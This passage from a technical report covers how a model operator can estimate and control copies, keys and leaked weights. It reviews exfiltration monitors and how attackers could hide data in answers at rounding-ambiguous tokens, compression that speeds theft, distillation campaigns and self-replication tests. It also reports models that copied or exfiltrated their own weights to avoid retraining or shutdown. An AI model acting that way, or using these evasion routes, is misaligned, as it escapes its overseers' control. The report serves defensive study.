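| 1 (the lists are independent) | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 3 | 60 | 140 | 57% |
| 10 | 200 | 280 | 29% |

Every row fits the two lists perfectly, so no analysis of those lists can show which row is right. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) proves that any such estimate needs an assumption about how the unseen members relate to the seen ones, and that the data cannot test this assumption. Models that fit the observed data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. The paper concludes that analysts who cannot justify an assumption from what they know about the case should not give an estimate.

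A third list helps somewhat because it lets the analyst estimate the dependence between the other two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. It suggests that there is positive dependence in the hospital data it reviews, since the doctors who code a diagnosis often also notify the other registers. But the usual three-list model assumes no further interaction among all three lists, and that assumption can't be tested either.

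The closest large-scale precedent is an estimate of how many internet addresses were in use. For *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture*, Zander, Andrew and colleagues (2013) sent test messages to every allocated address and combined the replies with six other sources, including Wikipedia's edit histories and the server logs of a gaming platform. The test messages alone found 524 million addresses, and all seven sources together found 714 million. The team estimated that 950 to 1,090 million were in use, so the seven sources covered only about 66–75% of the estimated total.

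Zander and colleagues also tested their methods by a form of cross-validation. For each source in turn, they set aside the addresses that only that source had seen and estimated their number from the other sources. The simple two-list formula gave a correct range for one of the seven sources and was too low for the other six. More complex models, which allow for dependence, were right for five sources, nearly right for a sixth and too low for the seventh, the test messages. Servers on private networks appeared in none of the sources, and the team expected its own total to be too low. An operator that applies the method to its agents should likewise treat the result as a minimum, unless it has reason to think that its lists overlap less than they would by chance. This happens when billing covers only rented machines and the scan covers mostly the operator's own, and the formula can then give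 a total that is far too high.

### What it means to find nothing

An auditor may also look for unauthorised copies directly, by checking randomly chosen machines. Suppose the auditor makes n checks and finds nothing. If p is the share of machines that hold a copy and s is the sensitivity of the check, each check finds a copy with probability p × s, and the probability that all of them find nothing is (1 − p·s)ⁿ. The highest share still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. It is approximately

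p = 3 / (n × s)

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 checks with a sensitivity of 50%, up to 3 / 500 = 0.6% of the machines may still hold a copy. In a fleet of 10,000 that would be 60 machines.

The formula is well established. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the version without s to surgeons who want to know how common a complication could be when none of their patients has had it. Animal health authorities also allow for imperfect tests. In 2021 Ireland tested 398 foxes for the tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis*, using a test with a sensitivity of 78%. According to the *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2022*, the survey as a whole had a sensitivity of 95.6%, above the required 95%. The calculation above gives the same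 figure if one fox in a hundred carries the worm.

The Irish foxes came from hunting and wildlife research stations and were not a random sample. The assessors considered this adequate for wild animals, but it would not be adequate for hidden copies of a model. A tapeworm does not help a fox avoid hunters, whereas a person who hides a copy will choose a machine that auditors are unlikely to check. If the auditor picks the 1,000 machines from the operator's own register, the 0.6% applies only to machines on that register.

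The check's sensitivity is also hard to know. An auditor would normally measure it by planting ordinary copies and counting how many the check finds, but the real copies may be disguised. If the check finds only 5% of disguised copies, the bound after 1,000 checks is 6%, not 0.6%. False alarms are a known problem in recognising copies of a model, and the formula applies only once the auditor has ruled out every apparent hit.

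Random checks can show that copies are rare, but they are poor at showing that none exist. If one machine out of 10,000 holds a copy and the auditor checks every machine once at 50% sensitivity, the chance of finding it is only 50%. Five complete rounds would raise this to 97% if the rounds were independent, but a disguise that fools the check once will probably fool it every time. Disease surveys can tolerate this weakness because they are usually designed to test whether an infection exceeds some threshold, whereas an operator with leaked weights may need to know about a single copy.

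### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

According to the *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, proving with certainty that a population is free of an infection would require testing every individual with a perfect test. For a single computer, something close to a perfect test exists. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik published a method for small embedded devices called a proof of secure erasure. As *ASSURED* (2018) describes it, a verifier fills all of the device's memory with random data that the device cannot compress, and the device then sends the contents back. If a device with one gigabyte of memory secretly keeps 100 megabytes of old data, it has room for only 900 megabytes of the new data and cannot return the rest.

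The proof depends on knowing how much memory the device has. It also requires that the device have no outside help, since it could otherwise store the random data on another machine and return all of it without erasing anything. *ASSURED* notes that the method works only when the verifier and the device communicate directly. Research on such protocols has continued, for instance in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) and *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). Erasure is much harder to prove for a server in a data centre, which has network storage and thousands of other machines nearby, than for an isolated sensor.

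Even a method that worked on any server would show only that a particular device no longer holds the weights at a particular moment. It would not prove that every copy had been deleted, because the verifier cannot test a device that it doesn't know about or a disk that is disconnected. Someone holding such a disk could also load the weights back onto an erased machine the next day. An operator can therefore state that it has erased every copy on its list, and may estimate how complete the list is, but it cannot show that it has deleted all copies.

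### Why the measures should not be averaged

An average over copies or keys can overstate an operator's control because it counts every part equally, even when one part can restore the rest. An operator that has stopped 99 of 100 copies of a model scores 99% but may have little control, since one copy of the weights is enough to make more. An operator that has revoked 999 of 1,000 keys scores 99.9%, but if the remaining key can issue new ones, its holder can undo the revocations in minutes.

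The operator can partly fix this problem for keys by counting everything that somebody could reach with the keys that still work, including through any new keys those keys can create, instead of counting the keys themselves. In the example, 100% of the access is still within reach, which describes the situation much better than 0.1%. However, the operator needs an accurate map of which credentials can create others, and it has no such map for unlisted credentials.

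The same problem arises in control engineering with the Gramian. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is a popular measure of average controllability. In the two-armed machine, the trace is 1.01. If the right motor fails completely, the trace drops by only 1%, to 1.00, although the controller has lost control of half the machine. The smallest eigenvalue, which reflects the direction that is hardest to control, drops from 0.01 to zero. *Heterogeneity of Central Nodes Explains the Benefits of Time-Varying Control* (2016) gives the general rule that a positive smallest eigenvalue guarantees controllability, while a positive trace does not.

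Sahoo takes the lowest component for a similar reason. In the invented drone mission, an adversary feeds the drones false sensor data after 23 minutes, and the match between their beliefs and the commander's falls to 0.64, while the other five components stay at 0.85 or above. The lowest value triggers closer monitoring, whereas the mean of all six, 0.87, would have left the mission at "normal". Five minutes later, one drone largely ignores a correction, and the lowest value falls to 0.58. This restricts the drones to reversible actions, which the mean of 0.78 would not have done.

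Taking the minimum also has faults. The result depends on how the designer converts each component to a common scale. At the start of the mission, a correction that achieves 92% of its intended effect scores 0.92. When a later correction achieves only 40%, the scenario divides this by a target of 0.6 and scores it at 0.67. On the original scale it would score 0.40, on the border of a stricter level of restrictions. A component can also be an average. One unresponsive drone out of eight lowers the share of responsive drones to 0.875, which is still in the normal range, and one out of 100 would lower it only to 0.99. If the designer scored each part separately instead, the minimum would be zero whenever any part was lost, and an operator with one forgotten test key would get the same score as one whose weights had been stolen.

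A single score still helps a regulator who compares fifty operators and can't study four measures for each kind of part at each of them. An automatic system that must restrict agents within seconds needs a definite rule, but that rule doesn't require a combined score. An operator can set a limit for each measure and restrict its agents when any measure crosses its limit, which keeps the speed of Sahoo's scheme without forcing hours and percentages onto one scale. Operators can abuse a set of measures by publicising only the most flattering one, but a regulator can prevent this by requiring the same measures from all of them.

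The separate figures are also more useful than a combined score to the people who have to act on them. After a partial loss, an operator might report that it can account for 57–80% of its running instances, depending on how strongly its two lists are related, that it has revoked 95% of the keys it knows about, and that the slowest agent took 40 minutes to stop. It would list separately one stolen checkpoint that it cannot recover and one unrevoked key that can issue others. Its staff could see that they should revoke that key first and then look for a third source of data on the missing instances. They could not work out either step from a combined score of, say, 0.8.

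## Experiments on how much of a model's weights could leak

A stolen checkpoint counts as one lost part, but weights can also leak gradually. An operator that suspects a slow leak needs to know how many bytes have leaked and what somebody could do with them. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and an intruder sends them out at one megabyte per second. The intruder has all of them after about 11.6 days. If the operator can limit the leak to 0.5% of that rate, or five kilobytes per second, the theft takes about 6.3 years, and the model will probably be obsolete by then. But if the intruder first compresses the weights to a tenth of their size, the theft takes only about 230 days at the limited rate.

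The limit must apply to the combined output of all the operator's servers. If 10,000 compromised servers each send a different part of the weights at five kilobytes per second, the full terabyte leaves in less than six hours.

An operator can stop its servers from connecting to unknown addresses, but it has to let answers through to its customers. Researchers have therefore studied how much data an intruder could hide in those answers.

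### Checking answers for hidden data

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe weight theft as a game in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. An attacker who controls the server receives a random string of bits, representing the weights, and must write an answer from which an outside accomplice can reconstruct the string. A "warden" inspects the answer first, and the attacker loses if the warden flags it. A good warden rarely flags honest answers and keeps the attacker's chance of winning barely above that of guessing.

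Ordinary answers can hide data because a model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a random draw selects one. An attacker could replace some of the draws with deliberate choices, and the answer would still read normally. However, the draws follow from a seed, a starting number that the operator can record. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can calculate which tokens the server should have chosen.

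The calculation doesn't always give the same result. Computers round numbers, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and graphics processors change the order according to how many requests they are handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and then the rest of the answer changes too. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that four of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input produced different tokens. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left about 2% of tokens undetermined. An attacker can hide data at these points because a deliberate change there looks like a rounding error.

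In their design, the operator logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate server re-checks a random sample with a trusted copy of the model. The server reads each logged answer and calculates, for each position, which token the seed should have produced after the text so far. It doesn't generate a new answer, because that might diverge from the logged one after one token. It can check all positions at once, so checking takes less compute than generating. The server then estimates how plausibly rounding could explain each token. It treats a token as most dangerous if rounding is an unlikely explanation and the model also ranked the token low.

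Counting the tokens the server would accept at each position gives an upper limit on leakage for any method of hiding data, including unknown ones. A position can carry no hidden data if the server would accept only one token, and at most one bit if it would accept two. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the average is at most 0.02 bits per token. A free choice among 100,000 tokens could carry almost 17 bits.

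Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, verification reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, which would make a theft take at least 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

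The paper is less clear about how often the check flags honest output. Its abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. For a rule that judges single tokens, the first figure allows up to five false flags in an honest 500-token answer, and the second allows about one in every 20 such answers.

The limit also depends on several trust assumptions. The checking server must be honest and must not leak the weights itself. The log must record every message exactly as it was sent. Attackers must not be able to predict which answers the server will check. They must also not control the seeds, because an attacker who controls them can send a message without departing from the expected output. The paper is inconsistent on this last condition, because its threat model lets outside attackers choose the seeds for their own requests.

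A cryptographic proof that the server ran the model correctly would reduce the need for trust, but it is still far too slow for routine use. In *Seal, Then Sample*, one inference with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took about 13.9 hours, although checking the proof took only 46 seconds.

### Combining weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left it to operators to decide how many suspicious tokens should raise an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) report that in honest traffic from four models, 0.40–1.75% of tokens differed from the recalculated ones, but 41–87% of complete answers contained at least one difference. Raising an alarm for every difference would therefore cause constant false alarms.

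Their monitor instead keeps a running score, which rises when an answer contains differences that rounding can't easily explain and falls otherwise. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long it runs, as long as the prompts, model and equipment stay as they were during calibration.

The team simulated two attackers. The first didn't know the seed, and the monitor caught it in all 1,000 test streams for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. The second knew the seed and made changes only where rounding could explain them. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught the second attacker at 0.0258 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the second attacker within 250 answers, even at the higher rate of 0.0304 bits per token, because honest traffic from that model already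 contained more large differences. The monitor raised no false alarms, but the team built the 1,000 streams by resampling a small set of recorded answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials.

For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the 2025 classifier to raise an alarm at the first token in its most dangerous class. It missed the simpler attacker every time and raised alarms on at least 98% of honest streams. This is good evidence against alarms based on single tokens, but weaker evidence against verification in general, since the new monitor also works by recalculating outputs.

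At the undetected rate of 0.0304 bits per token, weights would leak slowly. If a service sends out a terabyte of text a day, at about four bytes per token, an attacker who used all of it could extract roughly one gigabyte a day and would need almost three years to extract a terabyte of weights. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens, so a limit that protects the weights may not protect the credentials on the same server.

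### Compression and the outbound limit

The 2025 estimates assume that weights can't be compressed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much smaller a thief could make them. Operators already compress models to save memory, but those models must still run efficiently. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training.

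The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing yields about 25%. The standard method is AQLM, which its designers intended for efficient use.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression with later repair | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Uncompressed | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | Uncompressed | 70.5 | 70.5 |
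| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

With the standard method, the smaller model's score collapses to the level of guessing at some point between two bits and one bit per weight, while with repair it falls gradually. A model with random weights scored only 25.6 after the same repair training, so the training did not supply the knowledge by itself.

At 1.15 bits per weight instead of the usual 16, the smaller model is about a fourteenth of its original size and loses only 1.6 points on the test. The test score understates the damage, because on a sample of web text the compressed model gave the correct next token about a third less probability (geometric mean) than the original did.

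The paper's larger claims have less support. It reports 16- to 100-fold compression with "minimal trade-offs", but the smaller model lost eight points at 28-fold. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not run full evaluations of that model. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more than the smaller one, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison doesn't show how size affects compression.

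Even 14-fold compression would cut the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from the 200 days that Rinberg and colleagues calculated to about two weeks. To make the theft take a year, the operator would have to limit the leak to about 0.02% of a terabyte of daily traffic, a limit 25 times as strict as 0.5%.

The kind of output matters at least as much as compression. Brown and colleagues model a theft of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, through 200,000 fake or compromised accounts, with hidden data making up a tenth of the output. Their formula divides the size of the weights by the amount of hidden data per day, and their assumptions give these times:

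| Daily output per user | Uncompressed weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These are rough estimates, and the chance of success depends heavily on another guess, which is how likely the operator is to notice the theft each day. Brown and colleagues assume a daily chance of 0.1%, which gives the compressed model an 83% probability of escaping through text alone. If the daily chance were 1%, the probability would be 15%. The estimates also don't account for the possibility that a faster leak may be easier to notice, so the shortest times are the least reliable.

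### What a fraction of the weights is worth

An operator that interrupts a theft needs to know what the thief can do with the weights already taken. At five kilobytes per second, a thief could extract 13 gigabytes in 30 days. That is 1.3% of a terabyte of uncompressed weights, or 13% if the weights are first compressed tenfold. Brown and colleagues assume, without testing it, that part of a model is worth far less than all of it.

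A compressed model retains some information about every layer, whereas an interrupted copy may lack whole layers, so the compression results don't show how useful an interrupted copy would be. A model processes text through its layers in order, so the holder has to fill any gap before the rest is useful. Brown and colleagues provide indirect evidence from their study of a defence that regularly rearranges the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They undid the rearrangement for one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and placed the layer in a smaller model, where it became useful after tens of training steps. Recovering the full model without the help of a smaller one was much harder. A single layer can therefore have some value to a thief who already has a related model, but the experiment doesn't show how many missing layers a thief could replace.

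An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves, for instance to specialise it in legal work. It is useless without the base model, but if the base model is public, a thief who takes the adapter has the complete specialised model. The number of bytes stolen is then a poor measure of the loss. An operator should record which base model each adapter needs and who can obtain that base model.

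Some of a model's weights can leak without a break-in. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of a commercial model by querying its public API. That layer converts the model's internal numbers into scores for each token and can't write text by itself, so the result mattered mainly as proof that an API could reveal weights at all. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the method harder. The large extraction campaigns that developers disclosed in 2026 targeted models' outputs rather than their weights.

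### Capability can leak without weights

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can also do it without permission. The developer then still has the weights and all four powers over its own model, but another system that the developer has no power over can now do part of what the model can do. The developer can close the accounts that collected the outputs, but this doesn't remove what the other system has already learned.

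Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese companies: about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave a longer account. The table combines the counts.

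| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
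| Zhipu | Ten days in June | Over 3 million | 273 in one part of the campaign |

The rows for Alibaba overlap in time, so their counts can't be added together. All the counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest, but other organisations describe similar activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports an operation that began by early July and extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models without breaking into any database. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI put the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

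The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much capability leaked. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models have typically performed much worse than the originals. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that the original model's safeguards did not carry over. Both can be true, since a copy may be much worse than the original and still much better than the model its owner could otherwise have built.

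Individual accounts can look harmless. In the Alibaba campaign of April to June, 25,000 accounts made 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. According to Anthropic, the signs appear only across accounts, when variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times and all target the same narrow skill. Anthropic used payment details, timing and network addresses to connect accounts. Closing them had a limited effect, because Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts after Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000.

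In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data collected by 90 to 99%. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave 15 million, almost as many as the three companies in the February disclosure collected together. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests could still be blocked. The reduction is also hard for Anthropic to verify, because the earlier and later totals both omit undetected campaigns.

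### What an audit of outbound traffic would miss

An audit that re-checks answers would pass every exchange in a distillation campaign, because the model did write those answers. The volume might not stand out either. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained two kilobytes, the average message size that Rinberg and colleagues use in one of their estimates, the total would be about 300 gigabytes over three months, or roughly 0.3% of the traffic of a service that sends out a terabyte a day. Long programming tasks produce more text, but the example shows why an operator has to compare accounts as well as count bytes.

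The audit would also miss weights that leave by another route, such as a backup, a developer's laptop or a disk carried out of the building. Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft and hidden signals in the timing of messages. They also exclude a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, since the trusted copy would give the same answers. Their experiments covered only text, although images, voice and video carry hidden data much faster in the calculations above.

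Privacy agreements can leave gaps in the log. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no prompts or answers, and Anthropic's September report describes a reseller that used such a service to hide what its users were doing. An operator could check these exchanges before deleting them, but it couldn't search them months later for a leak it hadn't suspected at the time.

Even a successful audit therefore puts an upper bound on the leak only for particular channels and dates. An operator with complete logs might be able to say that at most 13 gigabytes left through text answers in the past 30 days. If the intruder had access to the server for a year before the logging began, the figure doesn't cover that year.

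## Experiments on copying a model and recognising the copy

A thief can set up a stolen model on another machine by hand. If a model can set up copies of itself without human help, which researchers call autonomous replication, copies may appear that no person decided to make, and the operator's count may soon be out of date. The operator also has to distinguish copies of its model from other people's models, which many machines run for legitimate reasons.

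### The first replication tests

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself. They cover obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In some tasks the model has to pass a financial service's identity check or buy time on a cloud provider's machines. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%.

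The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep access to the machine. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, because the tasks were simplified and a model would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model that managed each of four steps 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time.

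Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying task at once. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, could copy themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) described later tests of 32 systems, each an open-weight model with a program that let it issue commands. The researchers told each system to replicate itself and gave it credentials for a target machine, which was actually a second isolated environment on the same server. The system had to transfer its files, work out which software the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements, and start a copy that answered messages. It had 40 minutes or two hours, depending on the model's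 size.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Success correlated fairly strongly with a model's score on a general benchmark (r = 0.69). The overall result was similar in *SOCK*, another benchmark from 2025, where eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task.

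Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models because an agent that calls a commercial model through an API can copy its own program but not the model. However many copies it made, the developer could stop them all by cutting off access to its servers.

### How good the early evidence was

Risto Uuk and colleagues graded this evidence in their October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the authors independently scored each study on three kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures the intended property, content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether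 the result would hold in other settings.

A study counts as "speculative" if it scores "insufficient" on any of the three criteria. If most of its scores are "caution", the review judges the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the result. Only a study with mostly "reasonable" scores can support a stronger judgement. Across all eight properties, the review judged loss of control "weakly plausible", and no study had high external validity. This judgement describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

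The review had only two studies of autonomous replication. The 2025 Fudan paper was evidence for it, and RepliBench was evidence against it. Both had reasonable construct validity but cautionary scores on the other two kinds of validity. Because their findings conflicted, the verdict under the review's rules was "speculative".

The studies conflict less than the label suggests. The Fudan team gave its systems access to the target machine, whereas RepliBench also tested whether a model could obtain a machine for itself. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, and Uuk and colleagues themselves call the two studies complementary. The label also doesn't reflect differences in study quality, since a property would get the same label even if all of its studies were poor.

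The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do. Its point about external validity will remain relevant for longer. A responsible researcher can't release a self-copying model on the internet to see how far it spreads, so the strongest kind of evidence about the most dangerous abilities may never exist.

### Replication tests from 2026

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) made the task harder by not giving the agent access to the target server. The agent had to break into the server, which the team had deliberately made vulnerable, and then install a working model on it. The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

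| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
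| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, from the release of Opus 4 in May 2025 to that of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, at about 65–90%, because there were only 36 runs, but it lies far above the result for Opus 4. The last column is relevant to an operator whose model still has its safety training. The fifth column is the better guide for somebody who holds the weights, since they can remove the refusals by further training.

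The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, ran it against a second target, and then repeated this with a third. Excluding refusals, the success rates were 19%, 9% and 6%. The chance of getting through all three targets without a failure is therefore about one in a thousand, although a failed copy can try again. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with nobody intervening after the first instruction. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but it doesn't measure how often one would occur.

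Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, far less than the median of ten days that Air and colleagues cite for companies to notice an intrusion. The copying leaves signs, such as large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors and new model servers, but these are routine at any company that works with AI. The agents also varied their methods from run to run. Some downloaded the weights from a public repository instead of copying them from the first machine, so even a perfect audit of that machine's outbound traffic would have found no weights leaving it.

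All the targets were easy. Each had one simple weakness, none of the usual defences, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. The agents also started with a known target server. In the real world they would have to find a vulnerable machine with enough graphics memory, and the team thinks this would probably be the main obstacle.

Cheaper hardware would weaken that obstacle. In experiments at Anthropic, reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter model got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). The model produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer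 would take about 21 minutes. In a third experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had to spread across eight simulated Android devices and reached all eight in four of five trials.

The simulated devices accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects stronger objections, including one from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, who argued that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He has a point about self-replication, because the model directing the spread ran on a separate server and the devices were too small to run it. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to shut off, but in their experiment, switching off that server would have stopped the spread. By their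 own rough estimate, small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate.

Developers' policies now give replication less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview still assesses "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one route to harm and a persistent rogue deployment inside the company as another.

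Most of these tests told the model to replicate, so they measured ability rather than inclination. The evidence on inclination is mixed. Air and colleagues write that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task noticed that people intended to shut it down and successfully copied itself without being told to. A system may therefore need a particular trigger before it tries to replicate, unless a person deliberately launches it as a replicating agent.

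### Recognising a copy from its answers

Suppose an operator has a list, perhaps from an internet scan, of machines that run unidentified models. If the machines accept requests, the operator can compare their answers with its own model's.

The most direct method starts during training, when the operator teaches the model to give particular answers to secret prompts, for instance an unlikely reply to each of ten nonsense strings. Later the operator sends the prompts to a suspect machine and counts the expected replies. If at least five matches out of ten count as recognition, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each prompt by luck, the chance of a false alarm is about one in 40 million.

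Further training (fine-tuning) can erase such a fingerprint. The test still recognises 95% of copies if each planted answer has a 70% chance of surviving, but only 15% if that chance is 30%. These figures assume that the answers survive or disappear independently, and the result could be worse if one round of training erased them all together. The method also can't identify a checkpoint saved before the operator planted the fingerprint. Whoever runs the suspect machine can log the prompts, so the operator probably can't use them many times.

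Other methods use the statistics of a model's ordinary answers and need no preparation. LLMmap, for example, compares a service's answers with those of known models and measures the difference as a distance. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) covers the broader question of whether one model derives from another. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and several unrelated models, then checks whether the suspect agrees with the parent more often than with the others. If the suspect's next token matches the parent's on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model's on 500, the gap is more than five standard errors. With the same percentages on 100 prompts, the gap would be less than two standard errors, which is weak evidence.

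The paper found that models customised in standard ways stay measurably closer to their parent than to unrelated models, and it reports high accuracy on real models. An operator whose weights have been stolen could still get false alarms from two kinds of related model. If the operator built its model on a public base model, other models built on that base will resemble it too. A competitor's model distilled from the answers of the operator's model may also resemble it, despite containing none of the stolen weights.

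The strictest way to compare two services is to test whether their answers come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The tester collects many answers to the same prompts from both services and measures how different the two collections are. To judge the result, testers commonly pool all the answers, split them at random many times and count how often the random split gives a difference at least as large as the measured one.

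*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied an equality test and LLMmap to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. The equality test covered three providers and eight model configurations. The models that one provider sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave different answers from the official models on both a mathematics and a science benchmark.

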